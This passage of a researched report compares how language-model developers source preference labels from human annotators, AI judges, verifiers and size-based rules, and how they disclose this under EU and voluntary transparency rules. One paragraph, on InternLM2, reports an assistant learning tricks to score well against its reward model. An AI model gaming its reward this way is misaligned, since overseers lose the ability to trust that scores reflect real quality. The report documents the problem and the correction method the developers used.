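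Several language models labelled these new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples, and their verdicts were combined. People therefore affected the silver labels both by revealing where the reward model was weak and by providing the examples that guided the judges.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs, and no one checked them by hand. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, Liu and colleagues kept the pair as it was. If it disagreed, they sent the pair to the language models, again with human-labelled examples. They also trained a separate reward model on only the human-checked pairs, to approximate the annotators' judgments. About five million pairs entered the dataset because their original labels agreed with this model and with either the language models or the best reward model.

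Most labels in the final dataset are therefore AI labels that another model has approved. All the pairs with original human labels went into the first stage, so people could have labelled or checked at most about 4 per cent of the 26 million pairs.

### How many pairs did people verify?

Liu and colleagues state that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification, but their description of the work points to a much lower number. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors, produced about 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over roughly nine months, for a total of about 78,000 to 117,000.

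| Total | Size | Human share if 500,000 | Human share if 78,000–117,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the first stage | about 1 million | 50% | 8–12% |
| Curated pairs | 26 million | 1.9% | 0.3–0.45% |
| All pairs collected | 40 million | 1.3% | 0.2–0.3% |

The lower estimate seems more likely. Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues advise other developers that on the order of 100,000 carefully selected, human-checked pairs are enough to train strong reward models. That figure is within the upper limit of 500,000, but their remark that human effort makes up "a couple percent" of the final training pool fits only the upper limit.

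The annotators could consult search engines and the leading language models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. They had to use a search engine to check facts, and they had a language model run code to check it. For pairs with an objective answer, a language model had often already marked each reply as correct or incorrect, and the annotator then read the reply "in general". Skywork forbade annotators to rely entirely on a model and made them responsible for the final verdict. Liu and colleagues write that they "still consider this process 'human annotation'". Nvidia also counted its HelpSteer3 labels as human, but barred those annotators from using language models.

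Each annotation took ten seconds to five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. In ten seconds, an annotator can approve a judgment that a model has already explained but can hardly read two long answers carefully.

### What human verification added

Liu and colleagues tested how much human filtering helped in the first iteration. They trained a reward model on a small, already filtered dataset, then added pairs that people or models had filtered and compared average scores on public tests of reward models. Filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which they say may be noise, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points.

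Another experiment varied what annotators could see and use. The starting model scored 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score to 71.4. Labels made with the model-written notes raised it to 72.1, and labels made under the full protocol, which included search engines and language models, raised it to 74.2. The full protocol's gain of 3.2 points is larger than the 2.3 points in the other experiment, and the paper does not explain the difference.

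The results show a clear benefit only when people and models worked together, which is a narrower conclusion than Liu and colleagues' claim that human curation is crucial. Unaided people added 0.4 points, and language models without human guidance added 0.1. Each annotation method was tested on a different subset of the data, and reward models trained on those subsets before the experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points, so both gains could be noise. The experiment also covers only one of eight iterations, because repeating the whole process would have taken too long.

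The comparison of labels has a similar limitation. Liu and colleagues relabelled their gold data using several methods and measured how often each method's labels matched the original verdicts.

| Who or what relabelled the pairs | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
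| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

People working without language models score lower than the combined methods, especially on objective questions. But annotators had used language models to produce the original verdicts, which gave methods that include such models an advantage. The table shows which method best reproduces Skywork's labels, not which is most often right.

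The annotators also concentrated on uncontroversial pairs with objective answers, and discarded those they could not decide. Liu and colleagues found many pairs too ambiguous to label, for example when both replies asked the user the same clarifying question in different words. They concluded that language models were more efficient and reliable than their annotators on mathematics and code. Skywork thus spent much of its human effort on questions that tools could answer, while Meta spent most of its effort on general conversation.

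### How Google's wording changed

Google has published less about its Gemma models, and its description of the labellers changes with each version. In *Gemma* (2024), Google writes that it collected human raters' preferences between pairs of answers and trained a reward model on them. It also used a more capable model to compare the assistant with baseline models, which helped it choose training settings and notice if the assistant was learning to exploit the reward model. The passage does not describe using these comparisons as training labels.

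*Gemma 2* (2024) refers to "labelled English-only preference data" instead of human raters and does not identify the labeller. The section heading, "Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback", suggests that people gave the labels, but developers sometimes use that name for the training method regardless of who judged the answers. Google is clearer about SFT, for which a larger model wrote most of the answers.

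Google again mentions people in its report on the next version, the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). It describes reward models "trained with human feedback data", alongside rewards from running code and from checking mathematical answers against known solutions. The feedback might be rankings by paid annotators, votes by users or both.

The table sets these statements beside those of Meta and Skywork.

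| Source | What people did | Number given | Total it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, chat | Ranked two answers and edited some of the winners | Shares by subject only | Human comparisons, number not stated |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, tools | Chose between two messages, or edited one if both were badly flawed | None | None |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, multilingual SFT | Supplied annotations, mostly open-ended prompts | 2.4% | Multilingual SFT data, size not stated |
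| Liu and colleagues | Checked pairs with search engines and language models | Fewer than 500,000 | 26 million curated or 40 million collected pairs |
| *Gemma* | Gave preferences between two answers | None | None |
| *Gemma 2* | Not stated for preference data | None | None |
| *Gemma 3 Technical Report* | Gave "human feedback data" | None | None |

### Judging, correcting and approving

Developers use the word "human" for three kinds of work on preference data. Annotators may choose between two answers before any model has judged them, may correct a model's answer, or may approve or overrule a model's verdict. Llama 3's annotators did the first two, and Skywork's often did something close to the third.

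Counts of first judgments are the most useful. Each judgment is a verdict on a pair, like an AI label, so a developer can count both and calculate the share of each. Nvidia showed that this is practical with HelpSteer3 by publishing the number of samples and the number of people who judged each one. Meta could have done the same for Llama 3 by adding one column to its breakdown.

Corrections are harder to count, because an annotator who fixes one digit and one who rewrites every paragraph both produce one edited answer. The share of words that people changed would be more informative, though it would understate the importance of small fixes such as a corrected digit. Meta published no count of edited answers, and such a count would also have included answers that a model rewrote at an annotator's request. For a final round of tuning on images, Meta used examples that "either humans or our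 best models" had rewritten and verified, so the two contributions cannot be separated.

The number of approvals measures how many verdicts people looked at. To show how much difference people made, a developer also has to report how often they overruled the model. Skywork's relabelling test allows a rough estimate. Language models working alone disagreed with the final human-checked label on 25 per cent of objective pairs and 37 per cent of subjective ones. If people checked between 78,000 and 117,000 pairs, their involvement changed between 20,000 and 43,000 labels, or less than 0.2 per cent of the curated dataset. The estimate assumes that the models in the test resembled those the annotators consulted. It excludes the much larger number of labels that people influenced indirectly, through the examples in the judges' prompts and the reward model trained on their verdicts.

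## Where does a model give the verdicts?

Skywork had language models judge pairs of answers, with human-labelled examples in the prompts. Other developers leave people out of the judging entirely. They get verdicts from a stronger model, have the model in training judge its own answers, or produce the two answers in a way that determines in advance which is better, so no judge is needed.

Constitutional AI was an early example of AI labelling. For UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, several models answered each prompt and GPT-4 scored the answers. Later open projects adapted this procedure.

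### A stronger model judges

In November 2024, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Tülu 3, a family of assistants built by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Ai2 also published the training data, so outsiders can count the labels. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe in *Tülu 3* how Ai2 made the labels.

For each prompt, Ai2 drew four models at random from a pool of open and proprietary ones and had each write an answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. Ai2 averaged the four ratings, marked the answer with the highest average as chosen, and picked one of the lower-scoring answers at random as rejected. Each pair therefore took 16 ratings, and the other two answers were left out of the training set.

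Ai2 started with 96,911 pairs whose answers all came from other models (off-policy data) and 19,444 in which one answer came from Tülu's own SFT version (on-policy data). It then added prompts from other sources, keeping those that improved test scores. The mix for the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model had 271,409 pairs.

| Part of the mix | Pairs | What decided the label |
|---|---|---|
| SFT prompts, off-policy answers | 96,911 | GPT-4o's ratings |
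| SFT prompts, one on-policy answer | 19,444 | GPT-4o's ratings |
| Prompts with an added constraint | 65,530 | GPT-4o's ratings |
| Users' prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations | 27,999 | GPT-4o's ratings |
| UltraFeedback prompts with new answers | 41,635 | GPT-4o's ratings |
| Prompts rewritten to relax a constraint | 19,890 | The way Ai2 made the pair |

GPT-4o's ratings determined the preferred answer in 251,519 pairs, or 93 per cent. Ai2 built the pairs in the last row much as Lambert describes for constraints. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one constraint, and the answer to the rewritten prompt became the rejected one. None of the labels in the table came from people.

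*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) puts the cost of GPT-4o's annotation at about $10,000, which is 4 cents per pair or a quarter of a cent per rating. Skywork's annotators cost an estimated 10 to 70 cents per judgment. At those rates, the same pairs would have cost between $25,000 and $176,000.

Ai2 found that the choice of model as judge made little difference. It had five models label the same 10,000 prompts and answers from UltraFeedback, trained an assistant on each set of labels, and averaged each assistant's scores over a range of tests. The averages were 57.3 with GPT-4o's labels, 57.2 with Llama 3.1 405B's, 57.0 with GPT-4 Turbo's, 56.9 with GPT-4o mini's and 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B's. Ai2 chose GPT-4o because it was easy to use, cheap per request and fast in bulk. The test included no human annotators, so it shows only that the models were roughly interchangeable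 as judges.

In another experiment, Ai2 generated more than 66,000 further pairs for prompts with an added constraint, such as a required format, and used a program to check whether the chosen answers obeyed it. Only about 26,000 did, so in about six pairs out of ten, the label favored an answer that failed the instruction. Ai2 doesn't report how the other three answers did, so GPT-4o may often have had no compliant answer to choose. Adding only the 26,000 verified pairs raised the score on IFEval, which tests checkable instructions, by just one point and slightly lowered the overall average. Ai2 used the unverified pairs in its final mix.

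Nvidia, with Nemotron 3 Nano, and Ai2 both found that more AI-labelled pairs do not always help. Four scored answers to a prompt can form up to six pairs, and the existing scores determine the preferred answer in each pair without new labels. Ai2 used this method to expand a version of UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 without adding prompts. The assistant trained on the larger set performed about as well on average as the one trained on the smaller set, and slightly worse on some tests.

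### Phi-4

Microsoft used GPT-4o on a larger scale for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in December 2024. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes two rounds of DPO, and GPT-4o labelled most of the pairs in the second. Microsoft collected answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 itself, combined them into pairs, and had GPT-4o score each answer for accuracy, style and detail. Depending on the dataset, the chosen answer was the one with the higher accuracy score or the higher average of all three scores.

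In the first round, most of the labels came from a verifier, through a method Microsoft calls pivotal token search. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a single token can determine whether a solution succeeds. Microsoft had the model continue a partial solution many times, checked how often the final answer was right, and found the tokens at which this success rate changed sharply. In one example, the word "negative" turned a possible failure into a likely success. Microsoft built a preference pair from each of these points. The prompt is the question plus the solution so far, the chosen answer is a single token that raises the success rate, and the rejected answer is one that lowers it.

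These labels record what works for a particular model, which a human annotator could hardly judge. In one of Microsoft's examples, two ways of clearing the fractions in an equation are equally valid, but the model makes fewer mistakes with one of them, so that one becomes the chosen answer.

| How Phi-4's labels arose | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A verifier measured the success rate of single tokens | 247,297 | 23% |
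| GPT-4o's accuracy scores | 532,000 | 49% |
| GPT-4o's average scores | 266,000 | 24% |
| Safety data and questions the model cannot answer | 46,842 | 4% |

The table combines both rounds and sorts GPT-4o's pairs by the names of Microsoft's datasets. It counts a pair of single tokens the same as a pair of full answers, so the verifier's share would be almost zero if measured in words. The last row may include human labels, because Microsoft used modified versions of existing preference datasets about helpfulness and harmlessness. Microsoft doesn't report how many labels came from people.

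Microsoft writes that it used DPO "to align the model with human preferences", but in the three largest rows, which make up 96 per cent of the pairs, the preferences came from GPT-4o or a correctness check. Neither that phrase nor the name RLHF shows that people made the judgments.

### The model judges its own answers

A developer that relies on GPT-4o depends on another company's prices and terms of use. It can avoid this by using the model it is training as the judge. The judge is then always available and improves as the model does, but it may fail to detect the mistakes it makes when writing responses.

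DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. In training it on general prompts, where no program could check the answer, DeepSeek had the model vote on answers and used the votes as feedback. DeepSeek described this as a constitutional AI approach. For its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which it built on DeepSeek-V3's base model, DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had judged. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair several times with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek averaged the results and kept only the pairs with a clear winner.

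Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had its 2025 model Kimi K2 compare its own answers using rubrics, some of which people wrote. Moonshot first used a mix of public and in-house preference data to teach the model to judge, then used tasks with checkable answers to keep its judgments accurate as training went on. The verdicts during reinforcement learning were therefore all AI labels, but human labels may have influenced how the model judged. Moonshot did not state how many of the initial preference labels came from people.

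### The way the answers were made settles the label

In July 2025, Geng and colleagues, several of them from Ai2, asked whether Tülu 3 had needed GPT-4o's verdicts. For each prompt, they used a small model's answer as the chosen one and the answer of an even smaller model from the same family as the rejected one. They did not compare the two answers, because the larger model usually writes the better answer.

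This works only if a model can learn from a pair whose chosen answer is worse than what the model already writes. Geng and colleagues hypothesize that it can, and call this the delta learning hypothesis, where "delta" means the difference in quality between the two answers. They first tested it on the number of bold headings in an answer, which is easy to count. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two raised it to 81.1. When they reversed the pairs, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings it hardly changed. DPO had taught the model whether to write more or fewer headings rather than how many to write, and when the pairs favored more, the model wrote far more than any answer in the data.

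The main experiment used Tülu 3's prompts and its 8-billion-parameter SFT version, with different answers and labels. The table gives the average score on 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction-following.

| Preference data used on the SFT version of Tülu 3 | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over Llama 3.2 1B | 61.1 |
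| Qwen 2.5 3B over Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen answers, relabelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3's own preference data | 63.0 |

The best of the size-labelled datasets matched Tülu 3's data, which used GPT-4o's ratings and answers from models with 70 billion parameters or more. The size-labelled dataset led by 0.4 points, which is too little to show that it was better. The assistant trained on Tülu 3's data scored higher on IFEval (80.4 to 78.6) and lower on AlpacaEval 2 (32.8 to 36.1), a conversation test marked by a language model. When the 3B model wrote the chosen answers, generating the data took about 6 per cent of the original computation. Even the smallest pair of models helped, although the one that wrote the chosen answers scores 11.4 points below the assistant being trained.

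The row with GPT-4o's labels is the most useful for judging how much the verdicts matter, because the answers are the same and only the labels differ. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5 per cent of the pairs, so it would have reversed about 53,000 of the 271,000 labels. Yet the two assistants scored almost the same. Either GPT-4o's changes were often no improvement, or DPO works even with many wrong labels as long as the chosen answers are better on average.

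A larger quality gap between chosen and rejected answers helps up to a point. Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o score samples of the answers from 1 to 5. Scores after training rose with the gap until it reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two datasets made the assistant worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model, so even the rejected answers were much better than the assistant's own. DPO made both answers less probable, and Geng and colleagues suspect that it taught the assistant to avoid good behaviour. Nvidia had a similar problem when the rejected answers were only slightly worse than the chosen ones.

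They also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier. In their setting, α is a number that measures how closely a model's direction matches that of a perfect classifier, and α = 1 means no errors. The student is the model in training, with α₀. One teacher supplies the chosen labels, with α꜀, and a weaker one supplies the rejected labels, with αᵣ. Given enough dimensions and a suitable amount of training, the student very probably improves if

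(α꜀ − αᵣ)(1 − α₀²) − α₀s > 0

where s measures how far the student's errors line up with the difference between the teachers' errors. Suppose the student is right 80 per cent of the time (α₀ = 0.8) and the teachers 67 and 60 per cent (0.5 and 0.3). The first term is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student improves whenever s is below 0.09, although it is better than both teachers. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely line up, so s is usually close to zero. Language models are far more complicated than this classifier, but the proof shows why a gap between two poor teachers can be informative.

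Ai2 adopted the method for the Think version of its next model, *Olmo 3* (2025), which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the preference sets as pairing reasoning by Qwen3-32B, the chosen text, with reasoning by Qwen3-0.6B, the rejected text. Ai2 thus still preferred the larger model's text but no longer used only weak models, since Qwen3-32B has more than four times as many parameters as the 7B model that the set is named for. The developers of Instella-MoE reused the set. Their first attempt at DPO left the model less accurate than its SFT version, which they traced to settings specific to its architecture. After they changed these settings, DPO made the model's answers more helpful.

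Labels of this kind do not fit the division between human and AI labels. Two models wrote the answers, but neither compared them, and a person chose the rule. A developer that calls them AI labels is classifying them by the source of the answers. The same is true of the 19,890 pairs that Ai2 made for Tülu 3 by rewriting prompts.

### Can the size rule replace a judge?

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, dispute that model size can replace a judge's verdicts. They took a preference dataset that Ai2 had made for a small OLMo 2 model, with answers from many models and verdicts from an LLM judge. They then generated new answers to those prompts with pairs of models from the same family, and labelled the larger model's answer as the better one. Training OLMo 2 1B on the original data raised its average score on four tests by 4.8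 points, while training it on data from a single pair lowered the score by 0.1 points on average across the pairs they tried. With six other models, the original data raised the average score of all six, but data from one pair of Qwen models lowered the scores of three and left the other three unchanged or far below their scores with the original data.

Their explanation is that two fixed models differ in style as well as in quality. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its answers and the smaller one in 30 per cent. A rule that looks only for bullet points, and guesses when both answers or neither have them, then picks the chosen answer with an accuracy of

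½ + ½ |0.8 − 0.3| = 75 per cent

An assistant can satisfy many of the labels by using more bullet points, and adding more answers from the same two models would not help because the gap between the models stays the same. In the Qwen data, the chosen answer was the longer one in 82 per cent of answer pairs, against 55 per cent in the judged data. The OLMo 2 model pairs did not differ in length this way, but for one of them a simple classifier could usually tell chosen from rejected answers to mathematics problems by formatting alone. During training, assistants learned to tell chosen from rejected answers much more accurately on data from a single model pair than on judged data, but they did not make a matching gain on the tests.

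Curci and colleagues then took the answers from nine models, ranked in three tiers by test results, again without a judge. Three of the four assistants they trained improved more than with a single pair of models. Gemma 2 2B's gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. All four still fell well short of the results from judged data. Using a wider range of models therefore closed part of the gap, and the lack of a judge may explain some of the rest.

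This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' finding that the size rule matched judged data for Tülu 3 and for a 7B version of OLMo 2. The two groups trained mostly different assistants on different prompts, and neither tested models above 8 billion parameters. Curci and colleagues showed that the shortcuts exist, but they did not remove the style differences and train again, so they have not shown that the shortcuts caused the poor scores. According to Curci and colleagues, Ai2 found with Olmo 3 that judged pairs and size-labelled pairs each added something that the other lacked.

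### A judge's taste passes to the model

Curci and colleagues' objection applies to judges too. A judge biased towards long answers, confident wording or its own style will mark such answers as chosen, and training will make the assistant write more of them. Phi-4's test results are consistent with this. Microsoft compared the SFT version with versions trained on the verifier-labelled pairs, the GPT-4o-judged pairs, and both.

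| Test | SFT only | Verifier pairs | Judged pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (open-ended prompts, marked by a GPT-4 judge) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| DROP (questions about a text) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |

The judged pairs helped most on ArenaHard, which a related model marks, as Microsoft points out. They added only 0.5 points on MATH, and the DROP score fell by 11 points. Microsoft considers its DROP score misleading because of how the test is marked, so the decline may partly reflect a change in how Phi-4 phrases its answers. The ArenaHard gain is not entirely a matter of the judge's taste, since the verifier pairs, which GPT-4o did not judge, raised the same score by almost 10 points. But a developer that uses one family of models both to label the data and to mark the test cannot tell how much of the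 remaining gain is real.

Developers have several remedies, each for a different fault. Swapping the order of the answers, as Nvidia did, catches only a bias towards one position. Repeated votes, such as DeepSeek's, reduce errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If a judge is wrong at random 30 per cent of the time, a majority of three votes is wrong 22 per cent of the time and a majority of five 16 per cent. But if the judge always prefers the longer answer, the votes will be unanimous, and a check for agreement will accept the pair as reliable.

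Microsoft's use of accuracy scores counters such a fixed taste more directly. GPT-4o's scores for style and detail did not affect the result for the 532,000 pairs labelled this way, although it might still have rated fluent answers as more accurate. For an internal benchmark, Microsoft wrote detailed notes for the judge on what a good answer to each kind of question must contain, and reported that the judge's scores became more consistent and less affected by style. Ai2 instead changed the training, using a form of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability by its length, which reduces the reward for long answers. In its early tests of several training methods, this was the only one that improved on the SFT version.

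The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) says that the Shanghai AI Laboratory trained its reward model on up to 2.4 million preference pairs. Professional annotators compared answers from successive versions of the assistant, but the report doesn't give the share of pairs that humans labeled. After each round of reinforcement learning, the laboratory looked for tricks the assistant had learned to score well, and made pairs that contrasted answers from early and late in the round. It found that 20 to 100 such pairs were enough to largely stop the reward model from rewarding a given trick. Someone has to notice a trick before this method can correct it.

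## What do closed-model documents and the open-weight reports of 2026 disclose?

The Shanghai AI Laboratory published the size of its preference dataset, but not what share of the labels came from humans. OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their models' trained parameters private, disclose less. Their descriptions of how they trained GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, all released between July and September 2026, do not give the number of preference labels.

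### What OpenAI and Anthropic write about their raters

The developer of a closed model usually publishes a system card, a long document about safety tests with a short account of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has two paragraphs on training. OpenAI writes that it used "diverse datasets", filtered them to reduce personal information, and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before it answers. The two paragraphs do not mention raters, contractors, user feedback or AI feedback.

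In the card's safety sections, OpenAI credits part of Astra's better behaviour to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but does not say in that passage whether people, models or programs did the grading. It also generated training data with attacker models, which try to talk an assistant into giving harmful help.

European law led OpenAI to publish a fuller account, the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In it, OpenAI writes that it and its vendors "create data to help our models improve on a wide variety of tasks". Its one example is data resembling real office work, which experienced professionals produced. OpenAI also used people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT and its coding assistant Codex, subject to their privacy settings. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and some specialised models that OpenAI does not name generated synthetic data.

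People and models both contributed to Astra's training data, but OpenAI's phrase "create data" could mean writing prompts, writing answers or choosing between answers. It is therefore unclear from OpenAI's wording whether people gave all, some or none of Astra's preference labels.

Anthropic describes its raters' work more directly. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The company writes that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection means choosing the better answer, so people give at least some of Anthropic's preference labels. The company does not state how many people do this, how many labels they give, or how much of their work went into this model.

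The sentence also repeats the description of the work in the system card for Claude 4, a 2025 model, which is quoted in the *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI companies on disclosure. The same wording would fit even if Anthropic had doubled its human labelling between the two cards or cut it to a tenth.

Anthropic changed its list of training data. The Claude 4 card included "data provided by data-labeling services and paid contractors" and data from users who had opted in. The 2026 card omits both and instead lists "public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models". This doesn't show that Anthropic stopped using labelling services, since the same card still describes the workers, and "private datasets" could include what they produce.

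Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among both the text and the image data. This confirms that preference labels helped train the model, but the summary does not identify who or what gave them. Anthropic adds that it may train on users' thumbs up or down and on data from employees' use of internal models. The summary does not mention paid raters.

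Other Anthropic pages describe the judging differently depending on their purpose. In a notice about personal data, Anthropic says that the model writes several responses to a prompt and human reviewers evaluate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. On an archived privacy page, it says that Claude has a "constitution", a set of written principles, to guide training and "to make judgments about outputs". Anthropic's report under the EU's Digital Services Act mentions both the constitution and human feedback. A reader who saw only the notice or only the privacy page might think that people alone or Claude alone did the judging.

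| Passage | Paid raters | Users | Models | Number of preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra system card, section on training | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned as judges | None |
| Astra training summary | Vendors and professionals "create data" | Interactions with ChatGPT, Codex and similar products | Generated synthetic data | None |
| Fable 5.1 system card, sections on training and crowd workers | Select preferences, evaluate safety, test adversarially | Not mentioned | Generated synthetic data | None |
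| Opus 5 training summary | Not mentioned | Thumbs, other feedback and chats that users allow Anthropic to use | Generated synthetic data | None |

The table lists all its models as generators of data. A model that compares two existing answers produces only a verdict, and neither company makes clear whether it counts verdicts as synthetic data.

### Open weights and human labels

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tend to describe training at greater length than developers of closed models do. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) documents a model with 314 billion parameters. Its overview of post-training describes a process that makes little use of preference pairs.

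The company began with SFT on a broad set of examples, some of which it generated to correct failures in a preliminary version. It then turned the resulting model into seven specialist "teacher" models. It trained the software engineering teacher with further SFT and the other six with reinforcement learning across 13 "verifier domains", using a method called GRPO. In GRPO, a model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's reward depends on how its score compares with the group's average. If two of four answers are correct and score 1, and the other two score 0, the average is 0.5, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the others less likely.

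Finally, Motif Technologies combined the teachers' skills in a single model through on-policy distillation. The student model writes an answer, and at each step a teacher assigns its own probabilities to the possible next tokens. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so if the student gives a token a 20 per cent chance and the teacher gives it 60 per cent, the student learns to use it more often at that point.

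None of these steps requires anyone to say which of two answers is better. Motif 3 may therefore have few preference labels or none, and if it has none, there is no human share to report. People could still have influenced the model by writing SFT examples or designing the verifiers. In some domains, the verifiers may have been LLM judges rather than programs that check answers, since Motif Technologies lists professional work among the model's skills and programs can seldom judge that on their own.

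Motif Technologies says it used about 12.5 trillion tokens for pretraining and estimates that 70 per cent came from collections published by Nvidia. Its overview of post-training gives the number of teachers and domains but not the number of examples or labels.

The documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Motif Technologies are consistent with Lambert's assessment that the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He also writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Ai2 published the preference data for Tülu 3 and its method for making them, but the labels came from GPT-4o or from the way Ai2 built the pairs, not from human annotators. Nvidia published HelpSteer3 and described its annotators in detail, but also trained its later judges on human data that it only mentions. Lambert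 helped develop Tülu 3 and knows the open projects well, but his judgment about closed models rests on what their developers have made public.

His account of why open projects use so few human labels suggests a bias in the public evidence. Many new teams use AI feedback or an existing reward model because human preferences are so expensive to collect. If the developers that publish the most tend to buy the fewest human labels, the public datasets will overstate the role of AI labels in the field as a whole, though no one outside the large companies can measure by how much.

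Data vendors cannot reliably fill the gap either. According to Lambert, some have named companies as customers without ever having worked with them.

### Does any rule require the number?

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, following an official template. The European Commission dates the obligation from 2 August 2025. The summaries for Astra and Opus 5 use this template.

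The template has separate parts for public datasets, private datasets from third parties, material the provider collected from the web, users' data and synthetic data. In the part on synthetic data, the provider must say whether it used any, give the type of content, and name the general-purpose models that generated it if they are on the market. The template has no part for human annotation and no question about how many preference labels the provider used or who gave them. Kieran Maynard notes on his blog that the template doesn't require proportions.

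The summaries have no dedicated section for annotators, so providers that want to mention them must choose where to do so. OpenAI described its vendors and professionals under "other sources of data", while Anthropic used that section to report that part of its corpus comes from physical texts it acquired. The Opus 5 summary doesn't mention paid raters, but this is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic used them.

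The template's size ranges are too broad to show whether preference labels came from people or AI. For text, providers choose one of three ranges, and both companies chose the highest, which starts at 10 trillion tokens. A million human-labelled pairs of 1,000 tokens each would be a far larger collection than HelpSteer3, but its billion tokens would make up at most 0.01 per cent of either company's text total. Replacing every human label with an AI one would not change the range. Providers may also leave "dynamic datasets" out of the estimate, and these might include answers that a model writes and a judge scores during reinforcement learning.

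The rule's purpose explains much of this. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its goal as greater transparency, so that people can exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives copyright holders as its example of who should benefit. A count of annotators' preference labels would not show a novelist whether a company had copied her books.

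Some providers have not met even these limited requirements. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project at Trinity College Dublin, found no summary for 46 models in a preliminary search. In its review of *Claude Opus 5*, the lab gave Anthropic's summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. One criticism was that Anthropic described the models that generated its synthetic data only as speech-to-text, language and vision-language models, without naming them. Their names would matter for preference labels if any of them also acted as judges, because a model can learn a judge's preferences in training.

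The best-known voluntary measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers have compiled since 2023. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators on how companies acquire data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (Stanford, 2025), but the researchers had also made several criteria stricter, so the fall does not prove that companies became more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers 13 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

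Five indicators concern human-generated and synthetic data, and Anthropic scored zero on all of them.

| What the company must disclose | Anthropic's answer or the evidence found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest sources of new human-generated data | Internal teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors", with no names | 0 |
| Instructions given to those sources | None for current models | 0 |
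| Workers' pay, location and protections | Wellbeing standards, but nothing on pay | 0 |
| Five largest sources of synthetic data | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Purpose of the synthetic data | Not disclosed | 0 |

The score for instructions is strict, because the assessors withheld the point only after failing to establish whether Anthropic still used the rater instructions it had published in earlier research. On working conditions, they acknowledged that Anthropic had published significant information about protections. Little is public about working conditions at other companies. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that tracks how developers follow its guidance, found that providers had not published research on risks from worker abuse and labour sourcing.

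A developer could score perfectly on these indicators without disclosing what share of its preference labels came from people. The index's sample answer on human-generated data names an internal team and one outside vendor but gives no quantity. Its sample answer on the purpose of synthetic data describes a model that writes candidate answers for people to choose between. That usefully identifies who makes the choices but doesn't show how many labels they gave. The assessors count this arrangement as both human annotation and model generation in the indicator on ways of acquiring data.

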